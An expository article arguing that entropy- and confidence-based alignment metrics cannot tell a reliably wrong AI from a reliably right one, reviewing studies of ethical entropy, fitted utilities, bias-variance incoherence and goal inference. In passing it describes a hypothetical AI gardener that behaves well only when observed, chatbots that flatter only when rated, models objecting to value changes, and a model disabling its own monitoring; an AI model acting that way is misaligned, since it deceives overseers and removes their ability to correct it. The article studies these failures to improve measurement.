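# Why alignment metrics that reward confidence cannot tell confident misalignment from success

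## What confidence-based measures score, and what they leave out

A confidence-based measure rises as a system's answers, decisions or inferred goals become more concentrated, consistent or certain. Researchers often use such measures to judge artificial intelligence systems when they have no answer key. For example, they ask a system the same question forty times and count how often the answer repeats, or they use the probability the system assigns to its answer. Although high scores accompany correct answers on many tasks, a system that is reliably wrong can score as high as one that is reliably right. This follows from the formulas, so it applies to any system.

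Most of the systems in question are language models, which take a stretch of text and compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce an answer, the computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This procedure is called sampling. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A system is aligned to the extent that it does what its developers and users legitimately want, though people disagree about whose wishes should count. Confident misalignment means that a system does the wrong thing reliably or with high confidence. For example, a chatbot might give the same dangerous medical advice on every run, or a software agent might pursue the wrong goal on every task.

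The measures start from a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The outcomes may be the options of a multiple-choice question, the choice to comply or refuse, or a set of candidate goals. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses a classifier to sort a model's responses under five behavioural goals and computes an "ethical entropy" from the result. The probabilities come either directly from the model or from counting sampled answers. If 36 of 40 answers are B, the estimated probability of B is 0.9.

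### The largest share and the entropy

The simpler of the two basic scores is the largest share, max p, which is the probability of the most likely outcome. With K outcomes, it ranges from 1/K, when all are equally likely, to 1. It is called self-consistency when it is computed from repeated answers to one question.

The other score is entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over all outcomes and an outcome with zero probability adds nothing. The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when the K outcomes are equally likely, so a confidence-based measure rewards low entropy. Shannon introduced entropy in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to study how a message sent from one point can be reproduced at another. The meaning of the message does not matter for that purpose, and the formula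 has no term for it.

### Relabelling the outcomes

The distribution (0.9, 0.1, 0) over three outcomes A, B and C has a largest probability of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.325 nats. Swapping the probabilities of A and B gives (0.1, 0.9, 0). The largest probability is still 0.9, and the entropy is still 0.325 nats because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. If A is the right answer, the two distributions get the same scores even though the first puts 90% on the right answer and the second puts 90% on a wrong one.

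The same is true with other numbers of outcomes. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) shows that it also holds for several relatives of entropy and for the gap between the two largest probabilities. Each of these scores depends only on the probabilities sorted by size, which show how concentrated the distribution is but not which outcome has which probability.

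Drawing more samples does not recover the information that sorting discards. Four thousand runs estimate the 0.9 more precisely than forty do, but the 0.9 is the same in both distributions. A stricter threshold does not help either, because the two distributions have equal scores and so pass or fail together, whether the cut-off for accepting an answer is 0.8 or 0.95. Replacing entropy with a more elaborate function of the same sorted numbers would still give both distributions the same score. Distinguishing them requires separate information about which outcome is right.

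Sukumar and Thayasiyam also measured this problem in CLIP, a model that sorts images into categories given only the categories' names. A common way to make CLIP more accurate on unfamiliar images is to take many random crops of each image, keep the crops whose predictions have the lowest entropy, and average those predictions. They picked out the images on which the averaged answer was wrong although at least one crop gave the right category, so a better choice of crops could have repaired the error. They then measured how often a correct crop had lower entropy than an incorrect one from the same image. Across all images, the figure was 0.788 for one version of CLIP's image encoder and 0.738 for another, where 0.5 is chance. On the repairable errors, it fell to 0.503 and 0.501. They used one random half of each image's crops to decide whether the error was repairable and the other half to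 compute the figure, so this selection does not explain the drop. Choosing crops by entropy on these images was still slightly better than choosing at random, with 20.15% accuracy against 17.17%, but choosing them using the correct labels gave 84.03%.

Another experiment comes close to directly testing the relabelling argument. Sukumar and Thayasiyam fitted the same statistical model twice to the same probabilities, once sorted by size and once listed by category. Keeping the categories added 8.60 percentage points of accuracy on average and helped in all 40 combinations of dataset and encoder. The gain measures how much information is lost by sorting, but both fits used labelled images, so the experiment does not provide a method that works without labels.

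### Entropy against log loss

A small change to the formula removes the symmetry. The log loss is −ln p(right outcome), where p is the probability the system gave to each outcome. For the distribution (0.9, 0.1, 0), the log loss is 0.105 if the first outcome is right, 2.303 if the second is, and infinite if the third is. The entropy is 0.325 in all three cases.

Entropy and log loss are closely related, which helps explain why people read one as the other. Weighting the first two losses by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, which is the entropy. So entropy is the average log loss a system would get if its own probabilities p were correct, meaning that over many such questions the first outcome was right nine times in ten and the second one time in ten. If the right outcomes follow some other frequencies q, the average log loss is −Σ q ln p, which can be far higher.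 Using entropy as a stand-in for error therefore assumes that the system's probabilities are correct, which is what an evaluation is supposed to check.

Log loss is an anchored measure, meaning that its formula includes an external target and that confident wrong answers score worse than confident right ones. An external target is information from outside the measured system about what is right, such as a labelled answer, a written policy, an observed outcome or a user's stated goal. Plain accuracy is also anchored. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting honest probabilities.

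A measure that uses the label can still fail to distinguish a confident error from a confident success. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) defines a signed entropy, which equals ordinary entropy when a classifier's top prediction matches the label and its negative when it does not. In the running example, this gives +0.325 if the first outcome carries the label and −0.325 otherwise, so the measure distinguishes the two cases. At complete certainty, however, entropy is zero and changing its sign has no effect, so a single prediction that is certain and right scores the same as one that is certain and wrong. Labels can also be wrong. The method is designed to find mislabeled images, and it treats a lasting disagreement between classifier and label as evidence against the label.

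### Four cases

Crossing consistency with correctness gives four cases.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | High score: reliable success | High score: high-agreement error |
| **Inconsistent** | Low score: right on this run, perhaps not on the next | Low score: scattered error |

A score computed without labels can separate consistent answers from inconsistent ones, but not correct answers from wrong ones. This does little harm when answers are inconsistent, because a low score is a reason to check them either way. But a consistent wrong answer passes as a success. Confident misalignment falls into this category, so it can't be detected without labels.

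In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) built an evaluation on this division, merging the two inconsistent cases under the name "randomness". One of their examples is an exam question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When they shuffled the order of the answer options, Llama3-8B switched between answers, while Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark marks both models wrong, but a consistency score ranks Llama3-8B-Instruct higher.

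They then ran four common detectors of false answers that need no labels, entropy among them, on 16 open models and three benchmarks. For each of the twelve pairs of detector and benchmark, they tested whether the average score differed between right and wrong answers, and whether it differed between consistent and inconsistent ones. They conclude that the detectors pick up consistency and not correctness, but the results are slightly better for the detectors than that. At the 5% level, the average score differed between consistent and inconsistent answers in eleven of the twelve pairs, and between right and wrong answers in six. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, none of the four detectors separated right from wrong. Most errors on TruthfulQA are consistent, so this failure is what we would expect from the table.

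### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long called the two axes of that table reliability and validity. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) quotes a short question for each, "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. Reliability is roughly what statisticians call precision, and validity is roughly freedom from bias. The paper's simplest example is measuring a person's height. Individual ruler readings vary, but the average of many converges on the true height if the ruler is not biased. If the first centimetre is sawn off the ruler, the readings agree with each other just as well, but their average converges on a height one centimetre too great.

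If we treat a language model as an instrument for measuring the right answer to a question, self-consistency is its test-retest reliability, the extent to which repeated readings agree. Treating self-consistency as a sign of correctness or alignment therefore uses a measure of reliability as a measure of validity. When a question has exactly one right answer, accuracy on that question is at most max p, the probability of the model's most common answer. We therefore know without labels that a model that splits evenly between two incompatible answers is wrong at least half the time. But high self-consistency doesn't guarantee high accuracy. If a model gives three possible answers with probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0), a sampled answer is right 90% of the time, 10% of the time or never, depending on which answer is correct.

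In the simplest validation procedure described in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the investigator gives the test, obtains an independent criterion measure on the same people, and computes the correlation. Often no adequate criterion exists, because the test is meant to measure a construct, a postulated attribute such as anxiety that can be seen in behaviour only indirectly. The paper gives the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. Further studies decide between the two by showing that the scores also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims, which counts against ambition.

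Alignment seems to be a construct of this kind, since no single test of it commands general agreement. A defender of confidence-based measures could therefore object that nobody has an external target to check them against. One can reply, following Cronbach and Meehl, that a measure without one perfect criterion needs more kinds of outside evidence. They also allow that people can come to trust a measure over the criterion that first supported it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched what felt hot to the touch, and now they trust the thermometer over the hand. Early intelligence tests won acceptance by matching teachers' judgements, and their makers would have dropped them otherwise. A confidence score could earn trust in the same way, but it would first need to be compared with outside evidence.

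The outside evidence also has to be independent. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program used in the United States to score defendants' risk of reoffending. COMPAS counts arrests as if they were crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of any other program that does the same, and the agreement would hide the shared mistake. Agreement between two confidence-based measures of a model can hide a shared mistake in much the same way.

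### Why researchers use these measures anyway

Labels are scarce. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) say that collecting new labelled data from the setting where a system will run is prohibitively expensive, especially if that setting keeps changing. For many questions about an advanced system's behaviour, nobody may be able to write the labels at all.

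Agreement is also evidence of correctness when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 40% of runs and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers. Most single answers are wrong, but the right one is four times as common as any other, so a vote over many runs will find it. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed this kind of voting on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree in their final answers more than incorrect ones do. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and agreement among the samples was highly correlated with accuracy.

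If the model in the example is still right on 40% of runs, but a single popular misconception takes 50%, the vote settles on the misconception, more firmly as samples accumulate, and the self-consistency score rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Measured results show both correct and mistaken consensus. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive but weak correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve settings tested. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) concludes, "Agreement is graded evidence, not certification."

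Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups. Without labelled examples, this method gave a wrong answer a higher entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of task and model. They offer it for arbitrary errors, which change from run to run, and write that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar result using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes trained to predict correctness could separate right answers from wrong ones, but probes trained to predict semantic entropy could not.

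None of this contradicts the relabelling argument, which concerns what the formula can express about a single distribution. The correlation between confidence and correctness is a fact about a particular model on a particular population of questions, and people know of it because somebody checked with labels or other outside knowledge. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) estimated classifiers' accuracy to within a few percent without any labels, but even it used outside knowledge in the form of logical constraints, such as that one thing cannot belong to two mutually exclusive categories.

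Garg and colleagues use a classifier's confidence scores, either max p or negative entropy, to estimate its error rate on new, unlabelled data. They first use labelled data to find the threshold at which the share of examples scoring below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of new examples scoring below that threshold is the estimated error rate. Across many kinds of changed conditions, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also prove that no such method can work in general. Even complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs does not determine accuracy on the new data without a further assumption about how the new inputs relate to their correct answers. They construct a case in which two standard assumptions fit the same data but imply different error rates for every classifier, so any method that is right under one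 is wrong under the other.

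## How concentrated a model's own goals appear

Researchers can't read a language model's goals directly, so they infer them from what the model writes, its choices between pairs of outcomes, or the pattern of its errors. They then measure how concentrated or consistent the inferred goals are. A model that reliably pursues a bad goal scores well on these measures.

### Ethical entropy

The clearest case of low entropy standing in for alignment is *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*. Its author, Samih Fadli, starts from an analogy with thermodynamics: AI systems drift away from their intended goals unless somebody keeps doing "alignment work" to hold them in place. To measure the drift, Fadli samples 100 responses to one prompt. A classifier, trained on 1,500 responses that people had labelled by hand, then sorts each response into one of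 five categories:

- Helpful and aligned: accurate, safe and in line with what the user meant.
- Helpful and misaligned: an attempt to help that goes against the user's values or constraints.
- Aligned refusal: the model declines a harmful request.
- Misaligned refusal: the model declines a harmless request.
- Off-topic or irrelevant.

The "ethical entropy" is the entropy of the five shares, and its maximum is ln 5 = 1.609 nats. Fadli measured it on 100 prompts, half from TruthfulQA and half from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Across four model families, base models averaged 0.70 nats. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, averaged 0.12. Fadli proposes that regulators set a ceiling of 0.2 nats.

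Anthropic and Google had not released true base models for Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, so Fadli used Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro as proxies, but both are tuned products, which weakens the comparison. The drift rates are a bigger problem. Fadli assumed that base models drift at a constant rate of about 0.013 nats per step and simulated 1,000 steps. That would add 13 nats of entropy, roughly eight times the maximum possible with five categories. In a separate case study of a chatbot, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions, or about 0.0007 nats per interaction.

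Better experiments would not fix the measure, though. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a small child. Of 100 responses, 97 are friendly and fluent but recommend a dangerous dose, and three give the right one. The responses are 97% helpful and misaligned and 3% helpful and aligned, so the entropy is 0.97 × 0.030 + 0.03 × 3.507 = 0.135 nats. The chatbot passes with a score close to the average for tuned models.

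Now suppose somebody asks another chatbot which household cleaners produce toxic gas when mixed, which someone might ask either to stay safe or to cause harm. Of 100 responses, 80 give a sensible safety warning and 20 decline, and the people who set the policy regard both as acceptable. The entropy is 0.500 nats, well above the ceiling of 0.2 nats, so this chatbot fails. With only two categories of response, that ceiling allows at most five responses in 100 to fall in the smaller one. By the relabelling argument, this limit is the same whichever two categories they are.

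Fadli does at least compute the entropy separately for each prompt. A model that correctly answered all 50 TruthfulQA questions and refused all 50 AdvBench requests would have zero entropy on every prompt. Pooling the responses would give the same model an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, almost exactly the figure reported for base models.

The fall in entropy from 0.70 to 0.12 may still reflect a real improvement. Developers tune models on human judgements of which responses are good, so we should expect tuning to concentrate responses in the acceptable categories. But this expectation comes from knowing how the developers trained the models. Entropy could have fallen by just as much if tuning had concentrated the responses on "helpful and misaligned" instead.

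### The drift alert

Fadli also proposes a monitor for models in use. For each new prompt, a program samples 50 responses, computes the entropy and compares it with the value for the previous prompt. If the two differ by more than 0.001 nats, the program raises an alert and starts retraining the model.

If all 50 responses are helpful and aligned on one prompt, and all 50 are helpful and misaligned on the next, the entropy is zero both times. The difference is therefore zero, and the program raises no alert. It takes the 0.2-nat threshold as an input but never uses it, and using it would not help here because zero is below 0.2.

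The monitor would constantly raise alerts over trivial changes. If all 50 responses agree on one prompt and 49 of 50 agree on the next, the entropy rises by 0.098 nats, about a hundred times the tolerance. The monitor would also raise an alert when a model with mixed behaviour settled into behaving well, because the program measures only the size of the change, not its direction.

"Effective alignment work" has the same defect. Fadli defines it as the base model's drift rate minus the rate at which the monitored model's entropy rises, and suggests a legal minimum of 0.01 nats per step. If a model's responses start half aligned and half misaligned and become entirely misaligned over 100 steps, its entropy falls by 0.0069 nats per step. With the base model's drift rate of 0.013, its effective alignment work is 0.013 + 0.0069, or about 0.020. That is twice the minimum and higher than that of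 any tuned model in the study.

### What the human labels validate

To check the measure against human judgment, Fadli had three annotators label 200 responses that the classifier had not seen. The entropy computed from their labels had a correlation of 0.91 with the entropy computed from the classifier's labels. This is good evidence that the classifier can replace human labellers for measuring entropy.

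The correlation of 0.91 is between two entropies, so it is not evidence that low entropy goes with alignment. If the labels "helpful and aligned" and "helpful and misaligned" were swapped throughout, for both the annotators and the classifier, every entropy would stay the same, and so would the correlation. Testing the link with alignment would require comparing entropy with something that changes under the swap, such as the rate of harmful responses to each prompt.

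The simplest quantity of that kind is the share of responses in the acceptable categories, p(helpful and aligned) + p(aligned refusal), which the classifier already provides. It is 3% for the dangerous painkiller advice and 100% for the question about cleaners. In the example the alert missed, it drops from 100% to zero. The external target is the annotators' judgement of what counts as aligned, which the training labels reflect.

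The classifier is accurate enough for this on the most important distinction, which is between helpful responses that are aligned and those that are misaligned. It mistook 2.1% of the aligned ones for misaligned and 2.8% of the misaligned ones for aligned. If those were its only errors, the painkiller chatbot would score about 6% instead of 3%. Fadli rejected a simpler set of three categories because it merged these two kinds of response, but then applied a formula that ignores the difference. The classifier is less accurate on refusals, confusing unjustified ones with justified ones in 8.3% of cases, which would make an overcautious model look somewhat better than it is.

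### Deception and goal drift

The share of acceptable responses measures only sampled behaviour. Fadli acknowledges that the five categories may not capture strategic deception, in which a system behaves well under observation while pursuing something else. In *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, Young (2025) separates deception from goal drift, in which a system openly pursues an unintended goal.

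Young illustrates the difference with two AI gardeners whose owners both want natural-looking gardens of native plants. Alpha has come to equate beauty with symmetry, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and readily explains why. Beta knows what its owner wants, but its own goal is to save computing effort, and a field of plain grass needs the least. It plants native flowers when the owner visits and lets the grass return afterwards.

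The formalism has four variables: the goal the human intends (G), the agent's actual goal (A), the agent's behaviour (B), and whether somebody is evaluating the agent (O, which is 1 if so and 0 otherwise). Young relates them using mutual information, I(X;Y), which is the average amount by which learning Y reduces the entropy of X. It is zero if X and Y are unrelated and equals the entropy of X if Y determines X.

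In goal drift, the gap is between the intended goal G and the model's actual goal A, so I(G;A) is far below the entropy of G. The behaviour B still reflects A faithfully, so I(A;B) stays high whether or not anyone is watching. In deception, the gap is between A and the observed behaviour, so I(A;B) is far lower when the model is being watched (O = 1) than when it is not (O = 0).

Ethical entropy measures only the spread of B. Alpha plants hexagons every time, so its behaviour has low entropy even though its goal is wrong. The share of acceptable responses would detect the problem with Alpha, because a person labelling the gardens would reject the tulips, but it would miss Beta during a visit, when everything the owner sees is acceptable.

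Young's framework locates the failure better than ethical entropy does because it includes the intended goal. But mutual information, like entropy, does not change when the outcomes are relabeled. Suppose half of all owners want a wild garden and half want a formal one, and an agent always adopts the opposite of its owner's goal. Anyone who knows the agent's goal can work out the owner's exactly, so I(G;A) reaches its maximum, ln 2, the value Young expects of an ideally aligned system. An alignment metric would have to measure how often the agent's goal matches the owner's, or how much the owner loses when they differ.

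The definitions also require goals that vary. Beta always has the same goal, so the entropy of A is zero and I(A;B) is zero with or without an observer. Beta is meant to illustrate deception, but it therefore doesn't satisfy the inequality that defines deception. Another of Young's proposed signatures, I(B;O|A), is positive for Beta. It measures how much behaviour depends on being observed once the goal is known.

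Young acknowledges that nobody can currently measure G or A in a language model, and proposes an experiment in a simple simulated world but reports no results. The practical suggestion is to vary whether the system appears to be under evaluation. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may have learned in training that agreement is the goal, or it may have learned otherwise and flatter only when there are signs that it will be rated. A hundred flattering responses collected under one set of conditions would fit both explanations equally well.

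### Utilities fitted to choices

Economists usually infer what people value from what they choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 23 language models. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They repeatedly showed each model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which it preferred.

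When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to pick whichever was labeled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. If each pair is presented in only one order, this habit looks like a firm preference for one outcome. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results turns the habit into a 50–50 split, and this made the choices much easier to predict.

The next step is to fit a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. The utility of outcome x is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent choices. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

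P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues choose the means and variances that best match the observed choices. If the fitted utilities also predict choices left out of the fitting, the preferences are coherent.

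Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences on every test. These models chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

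All these measures are based on confidence, and they don't capture which outcomes a model prefers. Reversing every one of a model's preferences would leave its scores unchanged, because each cycle would become a cycle in the other direction, decisiveness would stay the same, and changing the sign of every μ would give an equally good fit. A model that preferred more poverty to less and disease to health would be exactly as coherent as a model with the opposite preferences.

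Mazeika and colleagues treat coherence as evidence that models have values at all, rather than as alignment, and then look at what those values are. To compare lives across countries, they fit a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country and use it to estimate how many people in one country are worth one in another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

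More capable models objected more to having their values changed in the future, which is a problem if developers need to correct them. But they were more averse to gaining power by force. Coherence also rose with capability, so measuring it alone would not have revealed either trend.

To change a model's values, Mazeika and colleagues needed a target from outside the model, so they simulated a citizens' assembly, a group of people selected by lot to represent the public. A larger language model played six citizens per question, with profiles based on US census data. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on the assembly's votes raised its agreement with the majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on new questions. But the rate at which it chose its own highest-utility option in open questions, one measure of coherence, fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Because the target came from another language model, the higher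 agreement shows that the training worked, but not that the public would approve.

### Whether the preferences are stable

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that such choices reveal stable values. They repeated the comparison of lives across 11 countries with GPT-4o, using two rating scales. A four-point scale forced the model to favor one side, and it ranked some countries above others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

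An answer that never varies is perfectly consistent, so someone who used only the five-point scale would have concluded with great confidence that GPT-4o values all lives equally. With only the forced choice, they would have concluded that it values some lives more than others.

Their other experiments support the point more generally. They tested five models, mostly at temperature zero, where a model picks its most likely token at each step, so repeated answers hardly vary. Yet reversing the order of the options on an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of the option's text, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between human respondents from different countries. When models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking for an explanation first significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. Repeating a question in one format is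 therefore a poor test of whether a preference comes from the model or from the format.

Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They translated their questions into other languages, reworded them, added typing errors, changed the option labels and buried the questions in long software logs. The fitted utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these variations. But every variation kept the forced choice between two outcomes, which Khan and colleagues changed. Mazeika and colleagues also note that a model may deny favouring one country when asked outright. On that view, an answer of "no preference" hides a real leaning that the forced choice reveals.

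The two results are compatible. GPT-4o seems to have two repeatable tendencies, to favour some countries when it must choose and to avoid choosing when it can. Which tendency matters depends on the decisions the model will face in use. An exchange rate of ten to one may matter little for a model that would decline to rank lives at all, but it could matter a great deal in a system that has to allocate scarce medicine. Khan and colleagues add that their study is not an exact replication, because they averaged ratings instead of fitting exchange rates, and that preferences may be stable in some narrower circumstances.

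### Splitting error into bias and variance

The measures so far describe goals or preferences. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether a model fails in the same way each time. Consistent failure would suggest that the model is pursuing the wrong goal, and scattered failure that it is pursuing no stable goal.

A standard result from statistics splits a model's error into two parts, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it ranges from 0, when all the error is systematic, to 1, when all of it is scatter.

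The squared-error version is the easiest to work through. Each answer becomes a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. For example, a model might answer A on 90% of runs, B on 10%, and never answer C.

| Right answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| B | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| C | 1.82 | 0.18 | 2.00 | 0.09 |

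The variance is the same in every row because it depends only on the model's answers. The bias also depends on the right answer, so error-incoherence can distinguish a mostly right model from a mostly wrong one. It is higher for the model that is usually right than for the confidently wrong one, so a low score is a bad sign here. A model that gives the same wrong answer on every run scores exactly 0. For a model that is always right, the ratio is undefined because there is no error to divide by.

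Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing software bugs with automatic tests, and answering multiple-choice questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

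Harder questions take longer to answer, so difficulty could explain why longer samples are more incoherent. Splitting each question's samples at their median length controls for difficulty. The longer half was still substantially more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

The results for model size were less clear. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that minimises a simple mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

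Averaging several attempts also reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged, as the formula predicts. Averaging therefore makes a confidently wrong model's remaining error look more systematic.

### Disputes over "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that this conclusion relies on the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an incoherence of almost 1, but it hardly ever errs, and in everyday language we would call it extremely coherent. One of the researchers agreed in the post's discussion that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

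Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, replied that such a model would still be preferable, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary from run to run. That seems right for a single task, but error-incoherence sums variance and error over many tasks. Suppose a model behaves as in row A of the table on 99 questions and gives the same wrong answer every time on one more. Its overall error-incoherence is 17.82 / 21.8, or about 0.82, which suggests that its failures are mostly random. If that one question is whether to switch off its own monitoring, the average hides the most important failure.

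They also disagree about deception. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive system fits the framework easily because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which is bias. RobertM answers that the system would look friendly, and its errors would look incoherent, as long as anyone was measuring it. The two views are compatible under Young's variable O, since such a system would have high bias when unobserved, but the tests measure only observed behaviour.

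The finding about reasoning length has held up better, although its cause is unsettled. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one. If so, the extra scatter would come from the questions rather than the models. Splitting samples at the median controls for a question's difficulty but does not rule out this explanation.

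The evidence on how model size affects incoherence supports only a modest claim. RobertM reads most of the experiments as showing that incoherence stays the same or falls as models grow, while Sohl-Dickstein counts two of the three main settings as showing a rise. One of those two is a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, animals, humans and organisations, and such rankings are a weak basis for predicting how AI systems fail. After criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their summary to describe the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent.

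The critics mostly do not dispute the method's target, and in that respect it is stronger than the other methods in this section. Measuring bias requires a right answer, so Hägele and colleagues chose tasks that had one. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions and let models respond freely, there was no right answer to measure bias against. They instead converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and reported only how much those lists varied, which made their measure a confidence-based one.

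Measured bias also depends on the choice of target. Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts: the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to maximise users' ratings and then uses those same ratings as the target. By that measure, a chatbot that flatters everyone perfectly has no bias, variance or error. Detecting the second gap requires separate information about what the users wanted.

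## How certain an assistant is about what its user wants

An assistant often has to infer what a user wants from what they do. A robot arm might use a person's hand movements to infer which object to fetch, and a coding agent might use a programmer's edits to infer what the program is for. This goal inference usually produces a probability for each candidate goal. The entropy of those probabilities, called the posterior entropy, measures uncertainty about what somebody else wants, unlike the entropy of a model's own behaviour. Some designers use it to decide how much a system may do on its own, but it can fall almost to zero even when none of the candidates is what the user wants.

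### From actions to a probability for each goal

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, give a clear example of the method. A human and a robot move through a maze of locked doors to collect one of four coloured gems, and a program that observes them infers which gem they are after. It starts with a prior, which gives each gem a probability of 1/4. It also needs a model of how people act on each goal:

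P(action a | goal g) ∝ exp(Q(a, g) / T).

Here Q(a, g) is minus the lowest cost of any plan that starts with action a and reaches gem g. Actions on a low-cost route are therefore more probable, and T sets how often people stray from the best route. After each action, the program multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability of that action given that goal, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior.

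Suppose a step to the left has probability 0.6 if the team wants the blue gem and 0.2 if it wants any other. One step left raises the probability of blue from 0.25 to 0.5 and lowers the entropy from 1.386 to 1.242 nats. In the experiments, the program's inferences correlated at 0.96 with those of people who watched the same animations.

The team's goal was always one of the four gems. The rescaling makes the candidates' probabilities add up to one, so a goal that isn't on the list can never gain probability.

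### Letting entropy set who is in control

In shared control, a person steers a robot while a program helps. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use posterior entropy to set how much the program helps. Their program infers which of six items a user wants to pick up from the direction of the joystick and from where the user is looking. It divides the entropy by its maximum, ln 6, to get a normalised entropy Ĥ between 0 and 1. The arm then follows the path that minimises a cost, which is essentially

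Ĥ × (squared distance from where the user is steering) + (1 − Ĥ) × (average squared distance from the items, weighted by their probabilities).

At the start, all six items are equally likely, so Ĥ is 1 and the user has full control. If one item reaches a probability of 90% and the others have 2% each, Ĥ is 0.27, so the program's term gets 73% of the weight.

Twenty people tried the system. They took 4.4 seconds on average to retrieve an item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two earlier methods that set the level of help by distance. The program reached 90% confidence in a target after 2.6 seconds on average. The experimenters told participants which items to pick, so they could have counted how often the program was right when it was confident, but they don't report this. It was probably right most of the time, since moving the arm toward the wrong item would have slowed retrieval.

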